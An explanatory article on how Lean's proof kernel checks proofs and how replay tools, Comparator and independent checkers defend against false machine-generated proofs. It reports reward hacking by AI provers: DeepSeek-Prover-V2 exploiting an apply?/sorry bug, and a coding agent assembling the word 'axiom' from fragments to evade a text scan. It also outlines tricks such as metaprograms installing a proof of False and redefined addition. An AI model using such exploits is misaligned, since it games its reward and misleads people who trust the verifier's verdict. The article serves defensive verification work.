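# Independent proof checkers and verified kernels as defences against false machine-generated proofs

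## How a computer checks a proof, and where it can be deceived

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematics in a formal language. Users state definitions and theorems and supply proofs, and the program checks that every step follows from fixed axioms and rules. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians use them on arguments too long for referees to check with confidence, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. AI companies now use them to train language models, since a proof assistant can grade a proof without a human reader.

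One part of a proof assistant, the kernel, decides whether a finished formal proof is valid. The rest of the program is large and complicated, and includes notation, an editor interface and automation that searches for proofs. In principle, none of it has to be correct. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Independent checkers and verified kernels are defences for cases where that argument fails, either because the kernel itself is wrong or because a bad proof never reaches it.

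### A small theorem, from source text to verdict

Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* opens its chapter on proofs with about the smallest theorem there is. If p is true, then if q is also true, p is true:

```
theorem t1 : p → q → p := fun hp : p => fun hq : q => hp
```

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after it. In Lean, a proposition is a type (a kind of object), and the objects of that type are its proofs. The type `p → q` contains the functions that turn a proof of p into a proof of q. Proving the theorem therefore means writing a function that takes a proof of p (named `hp`), then a proof of q (named `hq`), and returns a proof of p. Since `hp` is already a proof of p, the function returns it and ignores `hq`.

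The kernel never sees that line of text. A parser first turns the characters into a syntax tree, and then the elaborator, the software that turns what a user writes into the full formal proof, fills in whatever the user left out. Here the missing part is that p and q are arbitrary propositions, so the elaborator adds them as two further arguments. For a serious theorem it does far more, including running tactics, the small programs that construct stretches of proof automatically. The result is a proof term, a complete expression in Lean's core language. With the names stripped out, the term for `t1` and the statement that it should prove look roughly like this:

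```
term:       λ Prop. λ Prop. λ #1. λ #1. #1
statement:  ∀ Prop. ∀ Prop. ∀ #1. ∀ #1. #3
```

`Prop` is the type of all propositions. Each λ introduces an argument and gives its type, and a number refers to an earlier argument by counting outwards from zero. The last `#1` in the term refers to `hp`, because `hq` is 0. The `#3` in the statement refers to p, because `hq`, `hp` and q are 0, 1 and 2.

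*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, describes the rules the kernel then applies. For `t1`, these rules amount to four steps.

1. The kernel confirms that the statement is a well-formed type with no dangling variables.
2. It works inwards through the term. At each λ it confirms that the argument's declared type really is a type, replaces the argument with a fresh placeholder that carries this type, and steps inside. After four λs only the placeholder for `hp` remains, and its recorded type is p.
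3. It works back outwards and puts each argument back. The inferred type grows from p to `q → p`, then to `p → q → p`, and finally to the same claim for all propositions p and q.
4. It compares the inferred type with the statement. They match, so the kernel adds `t1` to the environment, the table of everything it has accepted so far.

If the user had returned `hq` by mistake, the inferred type would have ended in q. The comparison would then have failed because the placeholders for q and p have different identifiers.

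This example is easy for the kernel because the two types match symbol for symbol. More often, comparing types requires computation. To accept that `plusOne n` equals the successor of `n`, the kernel has to look up the definition of `plusOne`, substitute, and simplify both sides until they agree. It also has built-in arithmetic for large numbers and a long set of rules for inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members (a list, for instance, is either empty or an element followed by a list). Most of the difficulty of writing a kernel is in these parts, and checking `t1` uses none of them.

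### What has to work for the verdict to mean anything

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if a simple program that anyone could write can check its proofs, however complex the software that found them. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who began the Automath proof-checking project in the 1960s. *Type Checking in Lean 4* takes its wording of the criterion from Adam Chlipala's textbook *Certified Programming with Dependent Types*, which says users can ignore bugs in the search and rely on "a (relatively small) proof-checking kernel". "Anyone" is an overstatement for Lean, since the guide describes writing a checker as "not an afternoon project", though within reach of a citizen scientist.

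Some systems don't write proofs out as terms. They represent a theorem as a protected kind of value that only a few trusted functions can create, and all automation has to go through those functions. According to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course page from Peano Lab, written-out terms have the advantage that people can store them, deliberately corrupt them in tests, and check them again later. The page adds that neither design is automatically sound.

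The trust base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to deserve belief. Some writers, including Avigad and colleagues, use the similar term "trusted computing base" more narrowly, to mean the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what must be trusted. Carneiro, whose master's thesis described Lean's type theory, starts with the soundness of the logic and goes down to hardware, firmware and an operating system that "didn't break or lie to you". The trust base also includes the axioms and the statement being proved.

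In Lean, `False` is a proposition with no proofs, and a standard rule, `False.elim`, turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything. Lean's textbook demonstrates this by deliberately declaring an axiom that `False` holds, then deriving 1 = 0 from it in one more line. Once the kernel accepts a proof of False, meaning a proof of a contradiction, every statement becomes provable, and the kernel's approval is no longer evidence that a statement is true.

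The cheat in the textbook's example is easy to see because Lean tracks the axioms behind each proof, as its *Axioms* chapter describes. The command `#print axioms` lists them. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the list should contain at most three standard axioms. The entry `sorryAx` means that the proof, or something it depends on, has a gap, and `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on a compiled program's output. Any axiom beyond these is an extra assumption, and the theorem can be trusted only if that assumption can.

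A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. It is worse than a bad axiom because the false proof need not assume anything unusual, so the axiom report can look normal.

### Four places where deception can happen

The ways to deceive a proof checker can be usefully grouped by which part of the trust base has to fail: the software around the kernel, the kernel itself, the software and hardware beneath it, or the statement being proved.

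An attacker may be able to bypass Lean's kernel because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, code that runs while Lean processes the file and that can build or alter declarations. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, tactics need no trust only if someone exports the proof as plain data and checks it elsewhere. A reader who relies on the original session must also trust the elaborator and parser. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter acknowledges that a metaprogram might, with effort, add unchecked values to the environment, and recommends a separate tool that replays the finished file through the kernel. Axiom Math's proof-checking service, *verify_proof*, trusts the Lean environment, and its documentation warns that "a sufficiently creative adversary" can make invalid proofs appear valid in this way. Axiom Math does not expect to change this, and directs users with untrusted code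 to slower, isolated tools.

A fault inside the kernel is a soundness bug in the strict sense. Carneiro (2024) recalls in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported one in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, with features including large-number arithmetic and nested inductive types, and these changes introduced some soundness bugs. Another came to light in July 2026. In the notes to version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) described incomplete handling of nested inductive types, which let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of False accepted. A post-mortem excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* connects this bug with an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Although a metaprogram delivered the bad declaration, this still counts as a kernel fault because a correct kernel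 would have rejected the declaration.

The kernel depends on the runtime (the support code that manages memory while a program runs), the compiler and the hardware. The blog post *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a Claude agent's attack on a compression library that had been proved correct in Lean. After more than 105 million runs on generated inputs, the agent had found no memory faults in the verified code but one in Lean's runtime. It was a heap buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it. Lean (2026) fixed what looks like the same fault in version 4.29.1, on 14 April. The post shows that the runtime could crash, and neither account describes anyone using the overflow to get a false proof accepted. But a program that can overwrite memory might in principle overwrite the kernel's data or its answer, even if the kernel's logic is correct.

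A theorem's statement can mislead a reader even when all the software works correctly. Avigad and colleagues give the example of a theorem that `mul x y = mul y x` for all x and y. If somebody has defined `mul` as something other than multiplication, the proof is valid but does not show that multiplication is commutative. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes cruder tricks, such as using Unicode characters that look alike on the screen to hide a changed definition. A minimal checker is not required to detect either problem, because the declarations are logically sound.

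### The verdict as a training reward

For most of their history, proof assistants were used by people who wanted their proofs to be right, and whose mistakes rarely happened to hit a soundness bug. Lean's validation guide now distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead, exploit bugs or compromise the system, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The way the models are trained is reason enough for this classification, even if they have no ill will.

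In reinforcement learning on proofs, a model tries to prove a statement many times, the checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training algorithm makes accepted attempts more likely in future. Because the reward depends only on the checker's verdict, an attempt that exploits a fault in the checker scores 1, just as a valid proof does, and the algorithm cannot tell them apart.

Training can also reinforce exploits more strongly on hard problems. In one common scheme, the algorithm reinforces each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the group's average reward. If 48 of 64 attempts at an easy statement succeed, the average is 0.75 and each success gets a reinforcement of 0.25. If only one of 64 attempts at a hard statement succeeds, the average is 1/64 and that attempt gets about 0.98, nearly four times as much. If the hard statement is false, the accepted attempt must be an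 exploit, and it gets the same reinforcement.

Exploits can also be reused on other problems, which real proofs rarely can. A proof of False can be used to prove any statement. If a model can honestly prove 30 per cent of its training problems, it gets an average reward of 0.3 by doing so, but it would get 1 with a reusable proof of False.

All this depends on the model hitting the exploit at least once, which becomes more likely over a long training run. If one attempt in ten million hits a fault, fifty million independent attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. A fault that needs several precisely coordinated declarations may be far too improbable for blind sampling to find, but the sampling is not really blind, since a model may have read public descriptions of earlier bugs and can write code that probes for new ones. Under these conditions, a soundness bug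 that honest users would not have met in decades can become a practical problem.

### Four positions on the defence

People who work on proof assistants broadly agree about these risks but disagree about where to focus their effort. Carneiro names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as three ways to stop mistakes in a checker. He expects testing to do little against soundness bugs, because they tend to be errors the developer never thought of.

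One camp wants many checkers, written separately, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. The Lean project has adopted this aim and says in its documentation that it is interested in having as many implementations as possible. Others want a small checker. They take the de Bruijn criterion literally and prefer a logic so plain that one person can read the whole program and see that it is right, even if proofs become longer or the system less convenient. A third camp wants a checker whose own code comes with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. This deals with errors nobody thought to test for, but it raises the question of which program checked that proof.

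The remaining position is that the weakest point lies outside the kernel. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) has the verifier check the answer and the human check the question, and thinks that people may be unable to hand over deciding what to ask. If so, even with a perfect kernel, someone still has to do the harder half of the work, which is reading the statement and judging whether it is the one they meant.

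## Replaying a finished proof away from the code that produced it

Replay means sending the declarations of an already processed file through a kernel again, in a clean state and without running the file's own code. People who disagree about how best to build a checker still accept replay as the minimum for a proof from an untrusted source. Lean's design gives metaprograms almost complete control over the system, and replay guards against this weakness.

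### How a declaration gets past the kernel

A new theorem normally enters Lean's environment only after the kernel has approved it. But the environment is also an ordinary value in the Lean language, so a metaprogram can make an altered copy of it. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, demonstrated this with a few lines of code posted on the Lean community's chat server. The metaprogram copied the environment, added an entry labelled as a theorem proving `False`, and made the copy the current environment, all without involving the kernel.

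Any later theorem could then cite the false entry. When the kernel checks a proof that cites an earlier theorem, it looks up that theorem's statement in the environment without rechecking the theorem's proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard ran the axiom report, `#print axioms`, on a theorem that relied on the false entry and got a clean result, because the environment listed the entry as a theorem, not an axiom.

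Lean 3 did not have this opening. Carneiro told Limperg that its environment was a sealed C++ object that metaprograms could change only through approved functions. One user asked the developers to restrict access again. Eric Wieser pointed out that access was probably left open so that Lean could load a saved environment without rechecking everything in it. Restricting access would not have solved the larger problem, because metaprograms run in the same process as the kernel. Joachim Breitner noted that a metaprogram with full access to the computer could in theory swap the kernel for a tampered one.

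Carneiro does not count the trick as a soundness bug, because it bypasses the kernel and leaves the logic unaffected. He would rather treat proof assistants as "proof compilers". Lean would produce a proof in a low-level language, and a small separate program, running in its own process, would check whether the proof is valid.

### What lean4checker does

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, promised a checker on the day of Limperg's post, and a contributor had a prototype working within 24 hours. The prototype became lean4checker. Lean has included it under the name leanchecker since version 4.28.0, according to the *Deprecated* notice on the tool's old page.

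When Lean finishes processing a file, it saves the declarations in a compiled file whose name ends in `.olean`. The checker starts a new process and loads the compiled files that this file imports, without rechecking them. It then reads the declarations that the file itself added, including any false declaration from a metaprogram, which is stored in the same form as the others. The checker sends each declaration to the kernel, which checks it as it did `t1`. If the kernel rejects a declaration, the checker reports the error.

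The prototype caught both tricks that people had posted in the discussion. In one, the stored "proof" of `False` did not have the type `False`, and the kernel reported the mismatch. In the other, the proof of the false theorem cited the theorem itself. That had worked in the original session because the theorem's entry was already in the table, but during replay it was not there yet, so the kernel reported an unknown name.

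This procedure would miss a false declaration in an imported file, because the checker does not recheck imports. The `--fresh` option avoids this by starting from an empty environment and replaying both the imports and the file itself. It runs on a single thread and can be much slower. Alternatively, a user can run the checker without naming a file, and it will check every compiled file it can find, including Lean's own library, in parallel.

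In all these modes the checker uses the same kernel that processed the file the first time, and Lean's developers say it is "not an external verifier". Replay catches declarations that never went through the kernel. But if the kernel has a faulty rule, it will apply that rule again, and some faults in Lean's large-number arithmetic have passed replay for this reason.

Replay also cannot check whether a file proves what it was supposed to prove. Carneiro later observed that a compiled file can pass simply because it is empty. This had been a curiosity, but DeepSeek's proofs made it a practical problem.

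### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of undergraduate competition problems. Surprisingly, the smaller model solved 13 that the larger one did not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they noted that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, which converts the size of a set into a natural number. They presented this as a distinctive way of handling problems about finite sets.

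Users on the Lean chat server soon found another explanation in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). Wang Jingting, who had been trying the small model, noticed that both sample proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and proved almost nothing else. This tactic searches the library for theorems that might help and prints suggestions. If none finishes the proof, it fills the gap with `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean should then warn that the declaration uses `sorry`.

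It took about two days to work out why no warning had appeared. People first suspected the software that passes proofs to Lean, then a limit on the number of messages. Thomas Zhu traced the problem to Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek had used. In that version, a failed `apply?` left behind a kind of `sorry` that suppressed all later warnings and errors. `Cardinal.toNat` caused a second problem by leaving a universe level undetermined (universe levels are the numbers that Lean uses to rank types by size). Because of this, Lean dropped the theorem without checking it in the kernel or adding it to the environment, and the first fault hid the resulting error message. Huajian Xin, a former member of the DeepSeek team, said that the previous model's pipeline had judged proofs by Lean's messages and that this one probably did the same. Such a pipeline would accept a proof if Lean printed no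 warnings or errors.

The effect on the published scores was small. Participants in the thread identified three faulty proofs, two from PutnamBench and one from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school competition problems. Volunteers ran the axiom report on all 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released, and only the faulty one was missing from the environment. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, rechecked the large model's 49 solutions and found no false proofs, but two of the formal statements were too easy, which reduced the count to 47. *ProofGate*, a later audit, covered 438 DeepSeek proofs from miniF2F and found no `sorry` in any of them. The 439th is probably the faulty proof, which DeepSeek had removed from its release.

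It is less clear which model was at fault. DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the small model had used the bug on several PutnamBench problems, but said that the large model's output did not show this behaviour. The developer who goes by GasStationManager was not convinced. The revised paper credits the large model with 17 of 18 problems in the category that contained the faulty miniF2F proof, down from 18 of 18 in the original. This suggests that the large model produced the faulty proof.

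Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, cite the case as evidence that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. The small model's tendency to use an obscure function that happened to trigger the bug does look like the result of training. Zhu at first attributed part of it to coincidence, but changed his mind for this reason. However, nobody outside DeepSeek has published an analysis of the training runs. A model that had fully learned to exploit the bug could have "proved" nearly every problem in the benchmark, and Jason Rute, an AI researcher who followed the case closely, was surprised that this one had not. One participant guessed that training had stopped too early.

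Accounts also differ on when Lean's developers fixed the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the fix to version 4.20.0, but people testing in the thread could reproduce the fault only up to 4.12.0. Zhu found a separate fault in the axiom report of version 4.19.0 during the same investigation, so the later date may refer to that one.

### Why replay needs a trusted statement

Several people said that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, agreed that DeepSeek should run it but explained that it would not have caught the error on its own. The false theorem was never in the compiled file, so the checker would have passed whatever was left. The axiom report would have exposed the problem, but only because Lean would have given an error saying that no such theorem existed.

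*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one line locally redefining addition as multiplication is enough to make Lean accept a theorem that reads 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid under the altered definition, so it passes the build, lean4checker and the axiom report. Lean still prints the statement with an ordinary plus sign. Rute wanted an official tool that would replay the proof, track its axioms and compare the theorem with a reference statement from someone other than the prover. He also wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of this tool as seriously as a kernel bug.

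Two tools of this kind already existed: Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework and GasStationManager's *SafeVerify*. Both reported the DeepSeek theorem as missing. *LeanParanoia* and Comparator came later. Comparator is the official tool from the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Unlike the others, it uses an export file, a plain data file that lists all declarations and proofs, which a separate checker can read without running any of the author's code.

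| Tool | Runs untrusted code? | Compares with a trusted statement? | Checks axioms? | Uses an export file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeVerify* | Not itself, but the user must compile the submission first | Yes | Yes, allows the three standard ones | No, reads compiled files |
| *LeanParanoia* | Not itself, but it needs a compiled project | No | Yes, against an adjustable list | No, replays through lean4checker |
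| Comparator | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes | Yes, against the user's list | Yes |

SafeVerify replays the submitted file but not its imports. Rute had asked Carneiro to look for a weakness, and he noticed that an author could therefore hide bad declarations in a second file and have the submission import it. GasStationManager's website avoids this by accepting only single files and checking them against a fixed installation of Lean. Carneiro also thought it would be hard to write a formal specification for SafeVerify precise enough to convince someone that passing the check means the theorem has been proved.

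LeanParanoia is for cases where no trusted statement exists. It partly compensates by searching the source text for suspicious patterns, such as local changes to notation. According to its documentation, it cannot guarantee complete soundness, and a tool with a trusted statement is recommended for important proofs. Text search is easy to evade. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that needed an extra axiom while working on a benchmark and assembled the word "axiom" from two fragments while the file was running, so the word never appeared in the source. Any of the three tools in the table should still catch this, because they also check the axioms behind the finished proof.

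### How Comparator works

Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, described its design before its release while answering Rute's questions in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). The user writes a challenge file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Comparator treats the challenge file as completely trusted and the solution file as potentially "arbitrarily evil", in Böving's words.

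1. Comparator compiles the challenge file and loads the result.
2. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the solution's metaprograms can do to the rest of the computer.
3. A separate process, also in a sandbox, converts the compiled solution into an export file.
4. Comparator reads the export file and checks that every axiom in it is on the user's list.
5. It compares the statement of each target theorem with the one in the challenge, symbol by symbol. It does the same for every definition that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions.
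6. It runs the kernel on the solution and accepts only if the kernel accepts.

The third step uses a separate process to guard against an attack that Böving considered possible in theory. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses that Lean follows without checking, so a carefully corrupted file might take control of the program that reads it. If that program also issued the verdict, the attacker could make it print "accept". In Comparator, the attacker would control only the exporter, which can pass data to the verifier but cannot issue the verdict.

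Each of the earlier tricks fails at a specific step. An entry that bypassed the kernel fails the sixth, because the kernel now has to check it. The redefined addition fails the fifth, because the challenge file uses the standard one. DeepSeek's missing theorems should also fail the fifth, since Comparator would not find them in the export file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the `apply?` bug as an example of a problem that Comparator does not address, but this is hard to reconcile with Böving's description. He expected the tool to catch cases in which Lean crashes before adding a theorem, because the theorem would be missing from the export file.

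Böving also discussed a remaining gap. A solution could change one of Lean's basic definitions that the challenge file never uses, and comparing the statements would not reveal the change. He thought this unlikely to matter in practice and noted that users can pass the same export file to other checkers. Rute expected that many proofs would arrive without a challenge file and that people would have to extract one from the solution. Böving thought that generating it automatically from an AI's output was an easy way to go wrong. If the trusted statement in the challenge file is misleading, Comparator will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

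A soundness bug in Lean's kernel made the value of a separate process clearer in July 2026. Patrick Hulin, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious metaprogram could get a proof of `False` accepted. The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, according to the notes to version 4.32.1, which fixed the bug (Lean, 2026). Checking within the original session could therefore miss the false proof. Comparator was not affected, because the kernel that gives its verdict never shares a process with the solution's metaprograms.

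Lean's developers played down the bug because a metaprogram in that position already has more direct ways to cheat, such as the one Limperg had posted. That is fair for anyone who relies on the original session, but the fault was in the kernel, and Comparator escaped it because of how the bug worked. If plain declarations could trigger a kernel fault, they would survive the export and reach Comparator's kernel intact. It is also unclear from the notes whether the bug affects leanchecker, which runs in its own process but reads compiled files directly.

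### The cost of checking everything again

In October 2025 Böving found that Comparator took 20 seconds to check a recent proof on one processor core. This was acceptable to people who wanted a final verdict on an important theorem, but too slow for people training models. Limperg told Rute and the others that expensive graphics processors sit idle while a training run waits for the checker to return its proofs. Böving guessed that training would need an answer within about a second, but he resisted adding a fast mode because saying that a proof had passed Comparator would then no longer have one clear meaning.

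Limperg is also one of the developers of AXLE, Axiom Math's proof-checking service, whose `verify_proof` tool skips replay to save time. Xin and colleagues describe the tool as a strict check that is fast enough for training. It compares the candidate with a formal statement and rejects `sorry`, extra axioms and declarations marked as unsafe. Skipping replay leaves a gap, which Axiom Math warns about in its documentation. Xin and colleagues demonstrate the gap with an example from lean4checker's test suite, in which a metaprogram installs a false theorem directly and `verify_proof` accepts it.

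They also measured how much time the shortcut saves. On 1,000 requests from the service's real traffic, the median check took 0.97 seconds with `verify_proof`, 10.1 with SafeVerify and 95.7 with Comparator. Comparator failed to finish 62 requests within ten minutes but agreed with `verify_proof` on the other 938. SafeVerify disagreed on seven, all false rejections. Lean includes the name of the surrounding file in the internal names of private declarations, so SafeVerify could not match helper lemmas that were identical in both files.

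The agreement with Comparator is weaker evidence than it looks. Both tools rejected 880 of the 938 proofs, and a rejected proof cannot be a successful exploit, so only the 58 that both accepted are evidence about false acceptances. If 5 per cent of the proofs that `verify_proof` accepted were exploits, a sample of 58 would still contain none about one time in twenty. The requests also came from customers whom Xin and colleagues describe as cooperating, and a model in training cannot be assumed to cooperate. Yet Xin and colleagues offer the service for training as one of its main uses, and they warn that a lax verifier would teach a model to game its reward.

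GasStationManager drew the stricter conclusion from the DeepSeek case and urged laboratories to put the safest available checker into the training loop, even at some loss of speed. The loss may be smaller than one would expect from the median times. Rute pointed out that a slow checker only has to run on proofs that have already compiled, and the same reasoning applies to proofs that have passed a fast check. On AXLE's traffic, a laboratory that sent only accepted proofs to Comparator would run it on about 6 per cent of requests. A proof that exploited a flaw in the fast check would still have to pass the slow one to earn a reward. The time saved would shrink as the model improved, because more of its proofs would pass the fast check.

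## The case for many independently written checkers

Comparator still relies on the official kernel for its verdict, so it offers no protection against a kernel fault that plain declarations can trigger. An independent checker, a proof checker for the same logic written separately from the official kernel, might catch such a fault. In March 2026, Leonardo de Moura argued for having many independent checkers because an attacker must then defeat all of them with one proof.

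### Why one proof must defeat them all

The argument has four premises:

1. Every checker reads the same file, so the attacker cannot prepare a different proof for each.
2. The user believes the theorem only if all the checkers accept it.
3. The attacker has to build a false proof around a particular fault. On other input, even a faulty checker gives the right answer.
4. The checkers fail differently, because their developers have made different mistakes.

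If the checkers have different faults, another checker will reject a proof that exploits a fault in one of them. The argument depends mostly on this condition, which nobody can guarantee in advance. It also requires that all the checkers read the same file and that all of them accept the proof, which a user can ensure.

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on that premise. If every checker must accept a proof, adding a checker never lets more false proofs through, because a false proof must then fool the new checker as well as the others. The new checker may also reject more valid proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the checkers as circles in a Venn diagram, and a user who runs several has to trust only that the area where they all overlap is free of soundness bugs.

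The protection gained from using several checkers depends on how independent their flaws are. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of finding an exploit for any given checker. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a one in a thousand chance of finding exploits for all three of a set of three checkers. If all three developers made the same mistake, the chance is still one in ten.

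The attacker must also fool all the checkers "with one proof", as de Moura puts it. An exploit usually contains a declaration that breaks the rules of the logic, and any checker without the matching fault will reject a file containing that declaration. If the attacker simply puts three exploits for three checkers into one file, all three checkers will reject it. This obstacle can sometimes be overcome. According to Lean's notes to version 4.32.2, Ramana Kumar combined a fault in the official kernel with an unrelated one in an independent checker.

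A unanimous vote would be especially hard for a model to learn to exploit during training. If the model is rewarded only when every checker accepts, a false proof that fools two checkers out of three earns no more than one that fools none, so training cannot lead the model gradually towards an exploit that fools all three. The model would have to find the whole exploit at once, or understand the checkers well enough to design it.

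### What a separate checker reads

The official exporter, lean4export, loads compiled Lean files and writes out their declarations and everything they depend on. *export format* (2015), a document from the Lean 2 source code, describes an earlier low-level format that contains only fully elaborated terms. Each name, universe level and expression gets a number, which later lines use to refer to it.

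Lean 4's exporter at first used the Lean 3 version of this format with a few additions. *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4* gives an example that takes the second component of a pair:

```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The top line gives the number 1 to the name `Prod`, Lean's type of pairs. The middle line defines expression 0 as the innermost variable, counting outward as in the proof term for `t1`. The last line defines expression 1 as a projection, which picks out one field of a record. The numbers after the command refer, in order, to name 1 (`Prod`), field 1 (the second, because counting starts at zero) and expression 0.

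The current format keeps this structure but writes each entry as a line of JSON, a common data notation. The old format could not represent names with spaces, which Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, had begun to use. Breitner (2026), in *Lean Kernel Arena*, said that the new format encodes text safely. It is not meant for human readers. In the same discussion, James Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a basic fact about addition whose proof in Lean is a single word. An export of Mathlib is 5.9 gigabytes.

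*Export format*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, calls an export file "a complete exit from the Lean ecosystem" and says that users need not trust the exporter. If the exporter damages a proof, the checker should reject it. If the exporter changes a statement, the proof may still be valid, but the checker can print the statement in readable form so the user can see that it is wrong. Printing catches the change only if somebody reads the statement or a tool such as Comparator compares it with the intended one. Users must also trust the checker's own parser and printer, since a parser that misread a definition would change the meaning of every theorem that used it.

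### What the checker has to work out for itself

An independent checker repeats the steps the official kernel took for `t1`. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it also confirms that each declaration has a new name and does not repeat a universe parameter.

The file contains the proof term but no record of the computation behind each comparison. If two types match only after the checker unfolds twenty definitions, its algorithm must determine which to unfold and in what order, so two correct checkers can do very different amounts of work on the same theorem.

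Inductive types need more care, because an export file contains some information that the checker should derive for itself. For example, the natural numbers have two constructors, zero and the successor of a number. From these, Lean generates a recursor, the rule for defining a function on every number or proving a statement about them all. The user supplies a result for zero and a method for getting from the result for n to the result for n + 1. The recursor comes with two computation rules, by which it returns the supplied result when applied to zero and uses the method when applied to a successor.

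The exporter writes the finished recursor and its rules into the file. A correct checker builds its own from the constructors and compares the two. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes the easy mistake of comparing the file's rules with themselves. This comparison always succeeds, so the file's author can choose any rules. In the test file, the rule for successors wrongly returns the result for zero. The checker's built-in arithmetic still gives correct answers for particular numbers, but the wrong rule applies to unknown ones, and the conflict leads to a proof of False. The independent checker nanoda accepted this file until a later version fixed the fault.

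Another example involves a flag that marks which recursors allow a shortcut. For a few propositions, such as equality, a checker may apply the recursor's rule without first finding out which constructor produced the proof, because there is only one possibility. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* wrongly puts the flag on the recursor for natural numbers. A checker that copies the flag from the file then has two rules that disagree, which again allows a proof of False. A checker can avoid this by working out from the type itself whether the shortcut applies.

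A developer who understands the logic can still make either mistake, because in both cases the checker has the right rules but an attacker has given it the wrong data.

### nanoda and the years without a second checker

Lean 3 users could choose between independent checkers, including trepplein, written in Scala, and an early version of nanoda. Those checkers did not support new features of Lean 4's kernel, such as built-in numbers and projections. In September 2021 there was also still no exporter for Lean 4 to produce input for them. The repository for lean4export dates from 1 March 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' *Plain-text declaration export for Lean 4*. Six months later, nanoda had only partial support for Lean 4, and no other independent checker for Lean 4 existed.

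Bailey (2024) announced in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, on 11 January 2024, that nanoda could check Lean 4 export files. Two months later, Carneiro presented lean4lean, which is written in Lean itself, as the first complete checker other than the official kernel. The two announcements seem to conflict unless Carneiro did not consider nanoda complete at that point. Early builds of Lean 4 had been available since at least January 2021, so for about three years the official kernel was the only full check on users' proofs.

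Nanoda took longer to come into regular use. Kim Morrison, who helps run Mathlib, asked in January 2024 what it would take to run the checker on the library automatically. Bailey reported in June 2025 that an automated job now ran it on every new tagged version of Mathlib.

Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, a language that prevents many kinds of memory error. The checker reads an export file from disk or as a stream and takes its settings from a configuration file. According to *nanoda lib*, the project's own description, this suits the use its developers expect to be most likely, which is running a suite of external checkers. The settings include a list of permitted axioms. In the configuration Bailey posted, nanoda leaves out any axiom not on the list, so no later declaration can depend on it. Support for built-in numbers and text strings is optional, so users don't have to trust that code when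 checking proofs that don't need it.

Nanoda's internal design differs from the official kernel's. The official kernel gives each placeholder a unique identifier, as in the check of `t1`, whereas nanoda numbers placeholders by their depth in the term. Bailey thinks this sometimes makes it easier to reuse earlier results, though he is not sure. He also uses simpler data structures, since nanoda only has to check finished files. Nanoda checks Mathlib in about half the time the official kernel takes. For large numbers, the official kernel uses GMP, a widely used C library, while nanoda uses a separate library written entirely in Rust. A mistake in GMP should therefore not affect nanoda unless the Rust library contains the same mistake.

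These differences make it plausible that the two checkers will fail in different ways. The projects themselves are less separate, because the Lean FRO supported Bailey's work.

### The faults in large-number arithmetic

Most of the early evidence for independent checkers comes from arithmetic. Lean defines natural numbers by counting up from zero, which is far too slow for computing with large numbers. The official kernel therefore uses fast native code for some operations. If the native code and the definition give different answers, a user can prove both answers, and hence a contradiction.

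*Contradiction?* (Himmel, 2021) reported in January 2021 that Lean 4's kernel had accepted a proof of False. Lean defines the remainder of n divided by zero as n, but the kernel's native code returned zero. The axiom report showed nothing unusual. Carneiro found the faulty line within seven minutes, and de Moura fixed it the same day. De Moura confirmed that users have to trust the native functions the kernel uses, and said he would add an option to switch them off. Lean 4 did not yet have a second checker to compare the kernel's verdict against.

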